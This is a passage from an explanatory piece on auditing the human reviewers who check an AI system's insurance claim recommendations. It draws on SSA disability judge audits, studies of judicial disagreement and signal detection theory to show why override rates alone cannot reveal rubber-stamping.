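Daugherty's approval rate alone would not have singled him out, because 191 judges approved more than 85% of their cases between 2005 and 2013. Coburn said his inquiry began when agency employees reported what they had seen. Daugherty's colleagues had complained about him for decades. Meanwhile, the Huntington office decided more disability cases than any other, and the agency sent the office's chief judge around the country to explain how.

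The agency's records contained several warnings that an auditor could have found without deciding whether anyone was disabled. Under rotation, Conn's clients should have been spread across the office, but they kept reaching one judge, who had transferred their cases to himself. Hearings were missing or very short. Honest judges reuse standard phrases, but 97 people are unlikely to have exactly the same limitations. None of these signs depends on how generous a judge is. The insurer could check for similar signs, such as a repair contractor whose claims keep reaching the same reviewer.

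### The files of 44 outliers

A few months after the hearings, auditors checked a random sample of approvals by judges who were both fast and generous. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) defined an outlier as a judge who had completed at least 700 cases and approved at least 85% in two of the years from 2007 to 2013. The 44 outliers, about 4% of all judges, had approved some 180,000 claims.

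The auditors read 275 of these approvals. They found 31 well supported and 216 questionable, and could not assess the other 28 because parts of the record were missing. They sent the 216 questionable cases to the agency's quality division, which would have let 88 stand, reversed 5, returned 108 to the judge for a new decision, and made smaller corrections to 15. Two sets of trained readers therefore disagreed about 88 of the 216 cases.

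The auditors estimated that 38 of the 275 approvals, or 14%, should have been refusals or dismissals. The 38 were the 5 reversals, 29 of the 108 returned cases and 4 of the incomplete files. The same rate across all the outliers' approvals would mean about 24,900 wrong awards.

The estimate may be too low. The figure of 29 is based on how often these judges had changed their decisions when the agency returned earlier cases to them, and a judge who approves almost everyone may approve again. A rough calculation also gives a higher error rate. If 65.8% of claimants qualified, a judge who approved 85% would have made at least 19 wrong awards in every 85, or about 23%. The rate could come out at 14% only if the outliers had stronger cases than their colleagues, the average judge was too strict, or the audit was too lenient.

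A comparison with other judges is more informative. In 2011 the quality division checked random samples of approvals before the agency paid them. It returned 17% of approvals by all judges and 32% of those by the 44 outliers. About 4% of all approvals in the sample, and 9% of the outliers', eventually became refusals or dismissals. An outlier's approval was about twice as likely as the average approval to end that way. The outlier definition was therefore useful for choosing which files to review, but roughly nine in ten of the outliers' approvals stood, so assuming that any particular one was mistaken would usually have been wrong.

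Judges with very low approval rates also varied in how their decisions fared on appeal. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Subsequent Appellate Actions on Denials Issued by Low-Allowance Administrative Law Judges* (2014) followed appeals against refusals by the 12 judges with the lowest approval rates in 2010. In the disability insurance programme, the Appeals Council reversed 4% of their appealed refusals, compared with 2% nationally, and returned 22%, compared with 19%. It returned 42% of one judge's appealed refusals. For another judge, it returned 14% and reversed none, both below the national rates.

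### The 2025 review

The most recent audit, SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), reached a more reassuring conclusion. It covers the 1,062 judges who completed more than 200 cases in the year to September 2023. They approved 57% of claims on average. The auditors looked more closely at the 12 judges with the highest approval rates (88% to 95%) and the 12 with the lowest (6% to 21%). Six of these 24 judges appear below.

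| Hearing office | Judge's approval rate | Office average |
|---|---|---|
| Greensboro | 95% | 61% |
| Orland Park | 91% | 42% |
| Sacramento | 90% | 69% |
| Stockton | 21% | 62% |
| Newark | 11% | 60% |
| Las Vegas | 6% | 57% |

The auditors asked 27 employees in nine offices why approval rates differ so much. Twelve mentioned how judges interpret evidence, nine mentioned access to health care and the amount of medical evidence, and seven mentioned the local population. Health care and population can explain why offices differ, but judges in the same office generally serve the same area. In one office, one judge approved 91% of claims and another approved 21%.

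The audit also reports that 17 of the 24 judges "generally aligned" with their offices. This means only that each judge and their office's average were on the same side of the national average. By that standard, the Greensboro judge was aligned despite being 34 points above the office average.

Part of the spread in approval rates depends on the agency's choice to leave out dismissals, which mostly happen when a claimant withdraws or abandons the case. A judge in the Dallas North office approved 140 of 160 claims, or 88%, but also dismissed 113. Counting dismissals, the judge approved 51% of 273 completed cases. The same calculation for all 1,062 judges gives about 43%, so the gap between this judge and the overall rate shrinks from 31 points to 8. A judge can influence how many claimants give up, so neither way of calculating the rate is neutral.

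The audit's main conclusion is that an extreme rate doesn't in itself indicate errors, because the Appeals Council found the 24 judges' decisions "generally accurate". This is right about extreme rates, but the evidence that the decisions were accurate is thin.

It consists mainly of the "agree rate", the share of reviewed decisions that the council left in place. Most of the 24 judges had an agree rate above 70%. That isn't a demanding standard, since the council left about 79% of appealed refusals in place nationally in 2010. The council reviewed between 2 and 159 decisions per judge. With two decisions, the rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With ten decisions, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

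The agree rate is also a poor guide to approvals. The agency defined it in 2013 as how often the council turns down requests for review, and those requests come from dissatisfied claimants. Only about 13 of the Greensboro judge's 244 decisions were refusals, so if the agency still uses that definition, the judge's agree rate provides almost no information about the rest.

Even a large and balanced sample would not settle the matter, because the council reviewed each decision for legal error, abuse of discretion and lack of substantial evidence rather than deciding the case afresh. Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, so when the evidence is mixed, an approval and a refusal of the same claim can both pass.

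The two judges with approval rates of 91% and 21% show how much this test can miss. If their cases were comparable, the judges would have decided at least 70% of them differently. The council might have upheld both decisions, but only one could be right, because a claimant either meets the legal definition of disability or doesn't. So at least one judge must have been wrong in at least 35% of the cases.

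The condition matters because nobody has shown that these two judges had comparable cases. The agency assigns cases in rotation but makes exceptions for urgent ones, and the 2012 audit found further departures from rotation. The 2025 audit doesn't report the kind of statistical check that Anderson and colleagues used for federal courts.

The same audit also contains less favourable evidence. Agency staff had carried out "focused reviews" of 12 of the 24 judges, reading 35 to 61 decisions by each, and found conclusions without enough evidence, incomplete records and evidence that judges had not fully evaluated. The auditors did not verify these findings. The agency chooses judges for focused reviews when something already looks wrong, so the other 12 may have done better.

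Focused reviews need a comparison group too. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Report Finds Poor Decision-Making in Disability Program Could Cost Taxpayers Billions* (2014) reports "numerous deficiencies" in all 48 focused reviews that the committee's staff examined. If reviewers find fault with every judge they review, their findings can't separate outliers from ordinary judges.

### What the agency changed

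Until 2011, according to the committee's staff, the agency measured only how many cases judges decided. It began publishing their approval rates in 2010 and then built a system to spot unusual patterns. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017) explains that the system combines approval rates with the number of cases completed, the number decided without a hearing, and how often a judge hears cases from the same representative. The agency doesn't open a focused review because of an approval rate alone. It also lowered the limit on new cases per judge from 1,200 in 2012 to 840 in 2014.

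The Washington Times (2014) reported that Acting Commissioner Carolyn Colvin told Congress, "We have had a problem. It's getting better." The number of judges who both completed 700 cases and approved 85% fell from 32 in 2009 to 7 in 2013. The number of judges who approved more than 70% fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2023.

Most of the decline in very high approval rates could have occurred because judges as a group became stricter, so these figures don't show that judges came to agree with one another. From 2010 to 2013 the average approval rate fell from 67% to 56%, while the standard deviation barely moved, from 16 points to 15. If the rates followed a bell curve, about 13% of judges would have exceeded 85% in 2010 and 3% in 2013. The limits on new cases also made it harder to reach 700.

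More encouragingly, fast approval, a plausible sign of rubber-stamping, was no longer typical of the most generous judges by 2023. In 2010, 9 of the 12 judges with the highest approval rates decided more cases than their office colleagues did on average. In 2023, only 3 of the 12 did.

Changes in an individual judge's rate are harder to interpret. Of the 24 judges with extreme rates in 2010, 6 still had extreme rates in 2016 and 9 had left. One judge's rate fell from 96% to 76% after two focused reviews and training. The judge's decisions could have improved, but a judge under scrutiny can also lower the rate by refusing more people. The agency had stronger evidence about another judge, because a second focused review found that his decisions now complied with its policies.

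### The limits of monitoring

US law gives these judges "qualified decisional independence". They must follow the agency's policies, but the agency may not press them to decide a particular case, or a particular percentage of cases, in a certain way. It can suspend or remove a judge only after the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate federal body, finds good cause. The agency believes it can't discipline a judge solely because of decisions in particular cases.

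To protect independence, regulations also forbid the agency to select approvals for review before payment based on who made them. It can conduct a focused review of an outlier's decisions, but only after they have taken effect. By the time auditors identified 216 questionable approvals in 2014, the agency could no longer act on them.

Some judges considered even focused reviews unlawful. Krafsur called them secret job evaluations, and Bridges said his review had violated the law protecting judges' independence. At the following day's hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Social Security Administration Oversight* (2014), Cummings, who wanted both independence and compliance, said the agency was walking "a real thin line."

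The agency had also put pressure on judges by asking them to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. Seven judges told the auditors in 2012 that colleagues who felt pressed to meet this target might have approved more claims because approvals are quicker. An internal study later found that the quality of approvals tended to fall as judges' output rose. A rule against approval quotas doesn't prevent this, because a target for speed can still favour the quicker outcome.

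### What to do with an outlier

An insurer would usually have more freedom than the SSA to inspect its reviewers' work, but an extreme approval rate would still justify only opening a random sample of the reviewer's files, along with a sample from colleagues who have ordinary rates. The colleagues' files provide a baseline. At the SSA, the 32% return rate for the outliers' approvals could be recognized as unusual only because the rate for all judges was known to be 17%.

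The threshold should depend on the current spread of approval rates among reviewers who handle similar claims, since a fixed threshold can flag 40% of reviewers in one period and very few in another. The insurer should also look for unusual transfers and repeated assessments among reviewers whose approval rates look normal.

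## Why can two reviewers with the same approval rate be doing different things?

A reviewer with an ordinary override rate may be catching all of the AI's errors or almost none of them. Suppose three of the insurer's reviewers each received 2,500 recommendations last year, of which 50 were wrong, and each reviewer rejected 79.

| How the reviewer works | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
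|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error but is sometimes too suspicious | 50 | 29 | 3.2% | 100% |
| Reads most files but misses some errors | 30 | 49 | 3.2% | 60% |
| Rejects claims at random without reading them | 2 | 77 | 3.2% | 4% |

A comparison of override rates would find no difference between the three, even with ten more years of claims. Fischman (2014) showed in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that such rates can only give a range for how often two judges would disagree.

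### The range of possible disagreement

Imagine that two reviewers separately decide the same set of claims. One would reject a share p of them and the other a share q. If the insurer assigns claims at random, each reviewer's actual override rate is a good estimate of that share. Call the share of claims that only the first reviewer would reject a, the share that only the second would reject b, and the share that both would reject c. Then

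p = a + c

q = b + c

disagreement = a + b = p + q − 2c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p − q = a − b. The override rates therefore determine the difference between a and b, but disagreement is a + b. Since neither share can be negative, the sum is at least as large as the difference. Disagreement is smallest when one reviewer rejects everything the other rejects, and perhaps more.

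It is largest when c is as small as possible. If p and q add up to less than 100%, the two reviewers may have no rejections in common, and they then disagree on p + q of the claims. If the rates add up to more than 100%, some rejections must overlap, and the maximum is 2 − p − q. Together:

|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

Fischman illustrates the range with two US Supreme Court justices, whose votes on the same cases are public. In the court's 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas cast a liberal vote in 29% of cases and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62%. Those rates alone show only that the justices disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. They disagreed in 41%, with Ginsburg alone casting the liberal vote in 37% and Thomas alone in 4%.

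At the insurer, two reviewers with override rates of 2% and 3% could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 5% of claims, or 25 to 125 claims out of 2,500. The AI is wrong on 2% of the claims, or 50. The reviewer with the 2% rate might reject exactly those 50 recommendations, while her colleague rejects 75 correct ones and misses every error. They would disagree on 125 claims but still agree on the other 95%. When most recommendations are correct, a high level of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well either person reviews.

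Reviewing more claims won't narrow the range of possible disagreement, but Fischman suggests a method that can: split the cases by type, calculate the limits for each type and combine them. Suppose the AI recommends payment on 1,500 claims and refusal on 1,000. A generous reviewer rejects 15 of the payments and 60 of the refusals. A strict one rejects 60 of the payments and 15 of the refusals. Both override 3% of recommendations, so from the overall rates alone, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 150 claims. Once the insurer separates the two kinds of recommendation, the minimum is 45 claims in each group, or 90 in all. Splitting the claims never widens the range, though it sometimes leaves it unchanged.

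### When equal rates would mean equal decisions

Two reviewers disagree as little as their override rates allow only if one is at least as strict as the other on every claim. Economists call this condition monotonicity. If it held, the insurer could work out how often the two disagree from their override rates alone. *Leniency Designs* (2025) points out that two equally lenient decision-makers would then have to make identical decisions. Researchers usually can't check the condition directly, because only one person decides each case.

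Researchers can compare judges directly in courts where several vote on the same case. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) gives the example of Coelho and Castro, two judges in the São Paulo Appeal Court who both voted in 59 criminal cases. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them and Castro in 3%, so they disagreed in 17%. The 11-point difference between their overall rates would require them to disagree in only 11%.

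Such reversals were common. In 35% of the São Paulo cases that five judges decided together, at least one judge who was usually more lenient voted for a harsher outcome than a usually stricter colleague. The same happened in 42% of criminal procedure cases in the US Supreme Court, which has nine justices.

Sigstad then tested whether researchers could have noticed this without knowing which votes belonged to the same case. He deleted the case numbers, treated every vote as a separate decision, and ran the standard tests for monotonicity. One test checked whether judges who were strict in drug cases were also strict in cases of violent, property and economic crime. They were, and none of the tests gave good grounds to reject monotonicity. An insurer that found the same reviewers strict on hail, water and theft claims could also be wrong to conclude that its reviewers differed only in strictness.

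The same research has reassured economists who compare defendants randomly assigned to strict or lenient judges to estimate, for example, how prison affects people's later lives. A summary of Sigstad's paper published by BI Norwegian Business School (2026) calls the findings a "green light" for such studies. Reversals between individual judges matter little in these studies because the estimates depend on how judges behave on average. Auditing reviewers is harder because the aim is to find out what particular people are doing.

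There is also reason to expect more reversals among escalated claims than among claims in general. Fischman notes that judges may agree on which disputes are strong or weak but not on how to rank the cases that reach court, because the parties settle the clearest ones. Similarly, the insurer's AI pays the small, clear claims itself, and reviewers who would agree about those may have quite different views about which of the remaining claims look suspicious.

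### Disagreement, indeterminacy and error

Fischman distinguishes three quantities that people often conflate when they argue about unequal decisions. Inconsistency is the chance that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law doesn't require a particular result. Error is the share of cases in which a judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires.

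A group's decisions can become less consistent while becoming more accurate. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Adding a third judge who is always right makes the court less consistent but more accurate. The same thing would happen at the insurer if 39 reviewers approved everything and the fortieth began to read the files. A manager who rewarded consistency would then tell the fortieth reviewer to change, rather than the other 39.

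Differences in rates still place a minimum on error. Suppose first that every claim has one right answer, and that a share r of the recommendations deserve rejection. A reviewer who rejects a share p must be wrong on at least |p − r| of the claims. If 2% deserve rejection and she rejects 5%, at least 3% of her decisions are mistaken rejections. The calculation needs a value for r, which the auditor usually doesn't know. Fischman therefore uses the value that makes the average error as small as possible, which is the median of the reviewers' rates. For reviewers with equal caseloads,

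average error ≥ average of |each reviewer's rate − median rate|

His example is a court of seven judges who approve 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. The median is 30%, and the judges' rates differ from it by an average of 12.9 percentage points. If every case has one right answer, at least 12.9% of the court's decisions are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because it equals this minimum only if the median judge is always right and the judges differ only in strictness.

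The minimum level of error is lower if some cases have no single right answer. The strictest and most lenient judges must disagree on at least 50% of cases, so at the other extreme, where none of the seven judges ever makes a mistake, at least 50% of cases must be indeterminate. Fischman's indeterminacy-error curve connects these two points. Any combination of indeterminacy and error below the curve is incompatible with the judges' rates. The rates don't show which combination above it is true, so choosing one requires some view of the law.

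The method fails when all the reviewers rubber-stamp in the same way. If all 40 approve every recommendation, their rejection rates and the median are zero, and so is the minimum error the method calculates. But 2% of their decisions are wrong, because they approve every mistake the AI makes. The minimum would also be zero if all 40 rejected 3.2% of recommendations at random.

An outside estimate of the AI error rate would help with the first situation. For the insurer, r is the AI error rate, so it can use 2% in place of the median. The minimum error for 40 people who approve everything then becomes 2%, which is correct. But a reviewer whose override rate is exactly 2% still gets a minimum error of zero. She may have rejected the 50 wrong recommendations and made no mistakes, or rejected 50 correct ones and made 100 mistakes in 2,500 decisions.

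Fischman also assumes that judges do not drift during the period he studies. A reviewer who rejected 5% of recommendations in the first half of the year and 1% in the second has a yearly rejection rate of 3%, the same as a colleague who rejected 3% all year.

### How much New York's asylum judges disagreed

Fischman applied these calculations to the immigration court in New York, using decisions from the same period as *Refugee Roulette*. To make the judges' caseloads as similar as possible, he kept only the 2,593 cases that were decided in 2003 and involved Chinese applicants who had first applied to an asylum officer. Among the 27 judges with at least 50 of these cases, approval rates ranged from 2% to 89%, spread fairly evenly. Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn applications as refusals, because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a judge who seldom granted asylum.

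In a conference draft of the article, Fischman calculated that two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the cases. Allowing for chance lowered the bottom of the range only to 26.6%. He called that adjustment provisional, but not seeing two judges decide the same case clearly created far more uncertainty than the sample size did.

At least 20% of the decisions were wrong if every application had one right answer, and at least 10% were wrong if the law left the answer open in 20% of the applications. The judges could have made no mistakes only if the law left the answer open in at least 84% of the applications.

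The judges' rates were so far apart that these strong conclusions were possible without reading a single file. The insurer's reviewers all have override rates of a few percent, so the same method would give a minimum error close to zero whether they were doing well or badly.

### How a second judge separates leniency from consistency

We can learn more from a court where two judges consider the same case in turn. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied refugee appeals at the Federal Court of Canada between 1995 and 2012. A government board has already refused the claims of the people who appeal. In the first round, one judge reads the documents and decides whether the claimant has an "arguable case". If so, a second judge holds a hearing and decides whether the board must reconsider. The second judge is usually someone else and rarely knows who handled the first round. The court assigns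 judges in both rounds without looking at the contents of the files.

First-round judges approved 14% of claimants for a hearing, on average. One judge could reach that rate by reading carefully and choosing the strongest cases, and another by approving claimants at random. Norris estimates that about 19% of all appeals would succeed if everyone got a hearing, so the second judge's claimants should succeed at about that rate. The careful judge's claimants should succeed more often.

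This works as long as second-round judges are more likely to approve a strong case than a weak one, even if they sometimes make mistakes. Over many cases, their decisions then show which first-round judge made the better selection.

The hearings succeeded 44% of the time, so first-round judges did considerably better than chance. For a judge at the 10th percentile, 37% of the approved claimants went on to win, compared with 56% for a judge at the 90th. These differences remained among judges with similar approval rates.

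Similar approval rates matter for the comparison because a lenient judge approves weaker cases even if she ranks them perfectly. Norris found that a claimant's chance of success at the hearing fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of additional leniency in the first-round judge. To compare judges with different rates, he built a model in which each case has an underlying strength that judges perceive with some error. A judge approves a case if its perceived strength is above her threshold, which represents her leniency. The size of her error represents her inconsistency.

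According to the model, two first-round judges with the same approval rate would disagree on 13.2% of claimants. An equally lenient colleague would reject 58% of the average judge's approvals. If two judges each approved 14% of claimants at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of them. Norris's dissertation, *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (2018), therefore describes the judges as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and random decisions.

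The 13.2% figure assumes that different judges make their errors independently. If they tend to misread the same cases, they disagree less often, and the model's minimum falls to 3.6%. Norris (2018) later developed a way to calculate limits on disagreement without assuming a particular shape for the errors, again using other court decisions on the same cases. The later version of the study finds that judges would disagree on at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the minimum that approval rates alone can establish.

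The two headline figures, 13% and 17%, measure different things. The 13% is an estimate for pairs of judges with the same approval rate, so it leaves out disagreement caused by differences in leniency. The 17% is a minimum for judges in general and includes those differences. It is therefore comparable to the 2017 estimate for all pairs, which was 23.1%.

| Share of appeals on which two judges would disagree | Judges with equal approval rates | All pairs of judges |
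|---|---|---|
| Minimum from approval rates alone | 0% | 8% |
| Minimum in the 2017 model | 3.6% | – |
| 2017 estimate, with independent errors | 13.2% | 23.1% |
| Minimum in the later version | – | 17% |

A minimum disagreement rate of 17% is possible even though judges approve only 14% of appeals, because two judges who each approve 14% and never approve the same claimant would disagree on 28%.

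Norris also examined why the judges disagreed. If they had lasting differences of opinion, for example about how much weight to give a procedural mistake by the government board, some pairs of judges should agree unusually often. He found no clear sign of such pairs, which suggests that judges mostly disagreed because they misjudged individual cases. Their consistency improved sharply during their first year on the court and kept improving for at least ten years. A high workload made judges with less than five years' experience less consistent, but not more experienced judges. If the insurer's reviewers are similar, a new recruit in a busy month could be making many more mistakes than a veteran with the same override rate.

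The measure has some outside support, since Norris surveyed refugee lawyers and their opinions of the judges matched his estimates reasonably well. But it still measures agreement with other judges. If most second-round judges shared a mistaken view of the law, a first-round judge who shared it would look better than one who didn't.

### A two-stage check at the insurer

The insurer could copy the Canadian arrangement by sending every rejected recommendation to a randomly chosen supervisor, without the reviewer's name. Supervisors would then re-examine about 80 claims per reviewer instead of 2,500. If they judged correctly, they would uphold 50 of the 79 rejections by the reviewer who finds every error, 30 of the 79 by the reviewer who misses some, and 2 of the 79 by the reviewer who rejects at random.

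Because all three reviewers have about the same number of AI errors to find, the number of upheld rejections is proportional to the catch rate:

catch rate = upheld rejections / (number of claims × AI error rate)

The insurer can rank its reviewers without knowing the AI's error rate, because that rate is the same for every reviewer. But it needs the rate to tell whether the best reviewer catches all of the errors or only a tenth of them. If every reviewer misses the same kind of error, the supervisors never see it, because approved claims don't reach them.

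### Which data would answer the remaining questions

To find out who is right, the insurer needs the correct answer for a random sample of claims, including ones where the reviewer accepted the recommendation. A second opinion shows only whether two people disagree, so someone still has to check the policy and the evidence to establish who made the mistake.

Second opinions are useful for measuring disagreement if people give them independently. Fischman mentions sentencing councils, in which judges separately recommend a sentence for a real offender before discussing it, and considers them more credible than surveys with invented cases. Sigstad's São Paulo data show how inaccurate the measurement can be without independence. Based on the judges' rates when they voted first, any two of them should have disagreed in at least 7% of cases, but pairs on the same panel disagreed in only 0.6%.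 This suggests that judges often went along with their colleagues.

Reviewers who see the same AI recommendation may agree with each other because it influenced them all. A blind second review removes that influence from the second opinion, because the second reviewer sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision. To measure how strongly the recommendation affects the original reviewers, the insurer would have to randomly vary what they see. Without some such variation, 40 reviewers who all defer to the AI look the same as 40 who have all examined the files and agree with it.

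Comparing rates cannot identify which approvals nobody examined. Even if the insurer knew that a reviewer's catch rate was 60%, it could not tell which of her 2,421 approvals followed a proper reading of the file. It would need evidence about each claim, such as a record of which documents she opened before deciding. If she never opened the plumber's report, she couldn't have used it, but opening it would not show that she had read it.

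## How do rare AI errors limit what an audit can see?

To measure how many AI errors a reviewer catches, an audit must use claims where the AI was wrong, and each of the insurer's reviewers gets only about 50 of these a year.

### What accuracy and override rates miss

Consider three reviewers. The careful one catches 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 1% of its correct recommendations. The rubber-stamper catches 5% and wrongly rejects 0.2%. The random overrider rejects 2.4% of all recommendations without reading a file. Final accuracy is the share of claims that are right after review:

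final accuracy = 1 − AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) − (1 − AI error rate) × false override rate

| Reviewer | AI errors caught, of 50 | Correct recommendations rejected, of 2,450 | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 35 | about 25 | 2.4% | 98.4% |
| Rubber-stamper | 2 or 3 | about 5 | 0.3% | 97.9% |
| Random overrider | about 1 | about 59 | 2.4% | 95.7% |

The careful reviewer catches 14 times as many errors as the rubber-stamper, but their accuracy differs by only half a percentage point, or about 13 claims a year. Both would meet a 97.5% accuracy requirement. The override rate easily distinguishes the careful reviewer from the rubber-stamper, but not from the random overrider.

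An insurer that knows the AI's error rate can still learn something from a very low override rate, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of decisions she rejects. The rubber-stamper rejects 0.3% of decisions and the AI gets 2% wrong, so she catches at most 0.3% / 2% = 15% of the errors. This calculation sets no limit for a reviewer who rejects 2% or more.

Review can also make decisions less accurate. When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer improves accuracy only if her catch rate is more than 49 times her false override rate. The reviewer who rejected 30 wrong recommendations and 49 correct ones left the insurer with more mistakes than the AI would have made alone. Her work may still be worthwhile if a missed error is much worse than a wrong rejection.

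### How many claims a re-check needs

Suppose an auditor re-checks a random 5% of each reviewer's year. Each sample would have 125 claims and an average of about 2.5 AI errors, though about 8% of such samples would have none. The auditor would find an average of 2.0 wrong decisions by the careful reviewer and 2.6 by the rubber-stamper. More than half the time, the careful reviewer's sample would include at least one error she missed.

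Statisticians usually plan a test around its significance level and power. The significance level, often 5%, is the chance of flagging a reviewer who meets the standard. The power, often 80%, is the chance of flagging one who falls short by a specified amount. At those levels, an auditor needs about 20 known AI errors to tell a catch rate of 70% from one of 40%. If the auditor flagged anyone who caught ten or fewer of the 20, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would be flagged about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 40% about 87% of the time.

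An auditor who has to find 20 errors among ordinary claims must re-check about 1,000 of them, or 40% of the reviewer's year. The requirement depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Catch rates to tell apart | Known AI errors needed | Ordinary claims needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 5% | 3 | 150 |
| 70% and 40% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 70% and 60% | 170 | 8,500 |

A fairly modest audit can therefore detect blatant rubber-stamping, but not a reviewer who has become somewhat less careful. The table compares one reviewer with a fixed standard of 70%. Comparing two reviewers is harder because chance affects both results. Telling 70% from 40% then takes about 42 known errors per reviewer, which is most of a year's supply.

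Re-checking 5% of all reviewers' claims yields about 100 AI errors, which is enough for the insurer to estimate the group's average catch rate to within about 9 percentage points. To judge individuals, the insurer needs more errors per person, which it could get by planting them.

### When most reviewers are doing their job

A second problem is that when few reviewers rubber-stamp, many of those flagged can be false alarms. Suppose 2 of the 40 reviewers rubber-stamp, and the insurer tests everyone with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the test flags 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 rubber-stampers and 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 other reviewers, so only 1.6 of the 3.5 flagged, or 46%, are rubber-stamping. If 10 of the 40 rubber-stamped, the figure would be about 84%.

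Testing every month makes false alarms much more likely. A reviewer who does nothing wrong has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the insurer should expect to flag 17 or 18 of its 38 honest reviewers during that time. Each test would also have less power, because monthly samples would be smaller unless the auditors did twelve times the work.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 reviewers and 12 months there are 480 tests, so each must use a level of about 0.01% to keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. This greatly reduces the tests' power. With 20 known errors per test, the auditor could flag only reviewers who catch five or fewer, and someone with a catch rate of 40% would do that badly only 13% of the time.

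The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the share of flags that are false. The auditor calculates a p-value for each reviewer, the probability that someone who meets the standard would do at least this badly, and sorts the 40 values from smallest to largest. To keep that share to 10% on average, the auditor compares the smallest value with 10% × 1/40, the second with 10% × 2/40, and so on. The auditor then flags every reviewer up to and including the last one whose value falls below its limit.

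The insurer could also retest flagged reviewers on fresh claims before drawing any conclusion. In the yearly example, about 1.3 rubber-stampers and 0.1 other reviewers would fail both tests, so about 93% of those who failed twice would be rubber-stamping. But each rubber-stamper would have a 36% chance of passing at least one test and going undetected. Retesting also can't fix a monthly scheme that treats every flag as a finding.

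### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

A reviewer can miss errors because she doesn't see them or because she is reluctant to act on what she sees. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can detect errors, and response bias is how readily she reports one given the evidence she perceives. The paper applies the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but an auditor must choose a standard of fairness before counting an output as unfair.

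Imagine that each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Files with a wrong recommendation usually leave her more suspicious than files with a correct one, but the two groups overlap. She rejects a recommendation if her suspicion is above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is zero when it lies halfway between them and rises as she demands more evidence. If suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups,

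d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Rubber-stamper | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Random overrider | 0 | 2.0 |

The random overrider has no sensitivity. The rubber-stamper is both less sensitive than the careful reviewer and more reluctant to reject a recommendation. If the careful reviewer only raised her threshold until she wrongly rejected 0.2% of correct recommendations, she would still catch about 49% of errors. The rubber-stamper catches 5%, so she must also be getting much less information from the files. Telling her to reject more often would mostly produce more wrong rejections.

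These estimates are unreliable when the AI makes few errors. If a reviewer catches both AI errors in her sample, her observed catch rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, recommends adding one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors. Two catches out of two then becomes 2.5 / 3 = 83%, and none out of two becomes 17%. The correction makes the calculation possible, but two errors still provide very little information.

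*EduPanel* (2026) reports a real pair of rates from experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, into which the researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, a sensitivity of about 1.1. About a quarter of the outputs they judged were planted errors. At the insurer's 2% error rate, reviewers with the same rates would catch 22 errors a year and reject 245 correct recommendations. The experts also changed their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error (21%) than after a correct output (17%), so noticing an error doesn't guarantee that a reviewer corrects it.

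A high threshold isn't necessarily a fault. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each mistake costs. A reviewer should reject a recommendation only if the evidence is at least this many times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right:

(share correct / share wrong) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a missed error)

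Each cost includes the benefit the insurer would have gained from the right decision. If the two costs are equal, the ratio is 49 when the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and 9 when it is wrong in 10%. With the careful reviewer's sensitivity, the best catch rate would be about 52% at the 2% error rate and 74% at the 10% rate. So a diligent reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will catch a smaller share of the errors as the AI improves. At the 2% error rate, the careful reviewer's actual catch rate of 70% is best if a missed error costs about four times as much as a wrong rejection. An insurer that wants a particular catch rate should therefore tell its reviewers how much worse one mistake is than the other.

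A similar calculation determines whether opening the file is worthwhile at all. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up ten hours, so checking everything saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. At a 2% error rate, a missed error would have to take up at least 50 times as much time as the check to justify checking everything.

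Measuring only the result can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of AI advice usually report accuracy or agreement with the AI, neither of which shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people demand.

### People miss more when targets are rare

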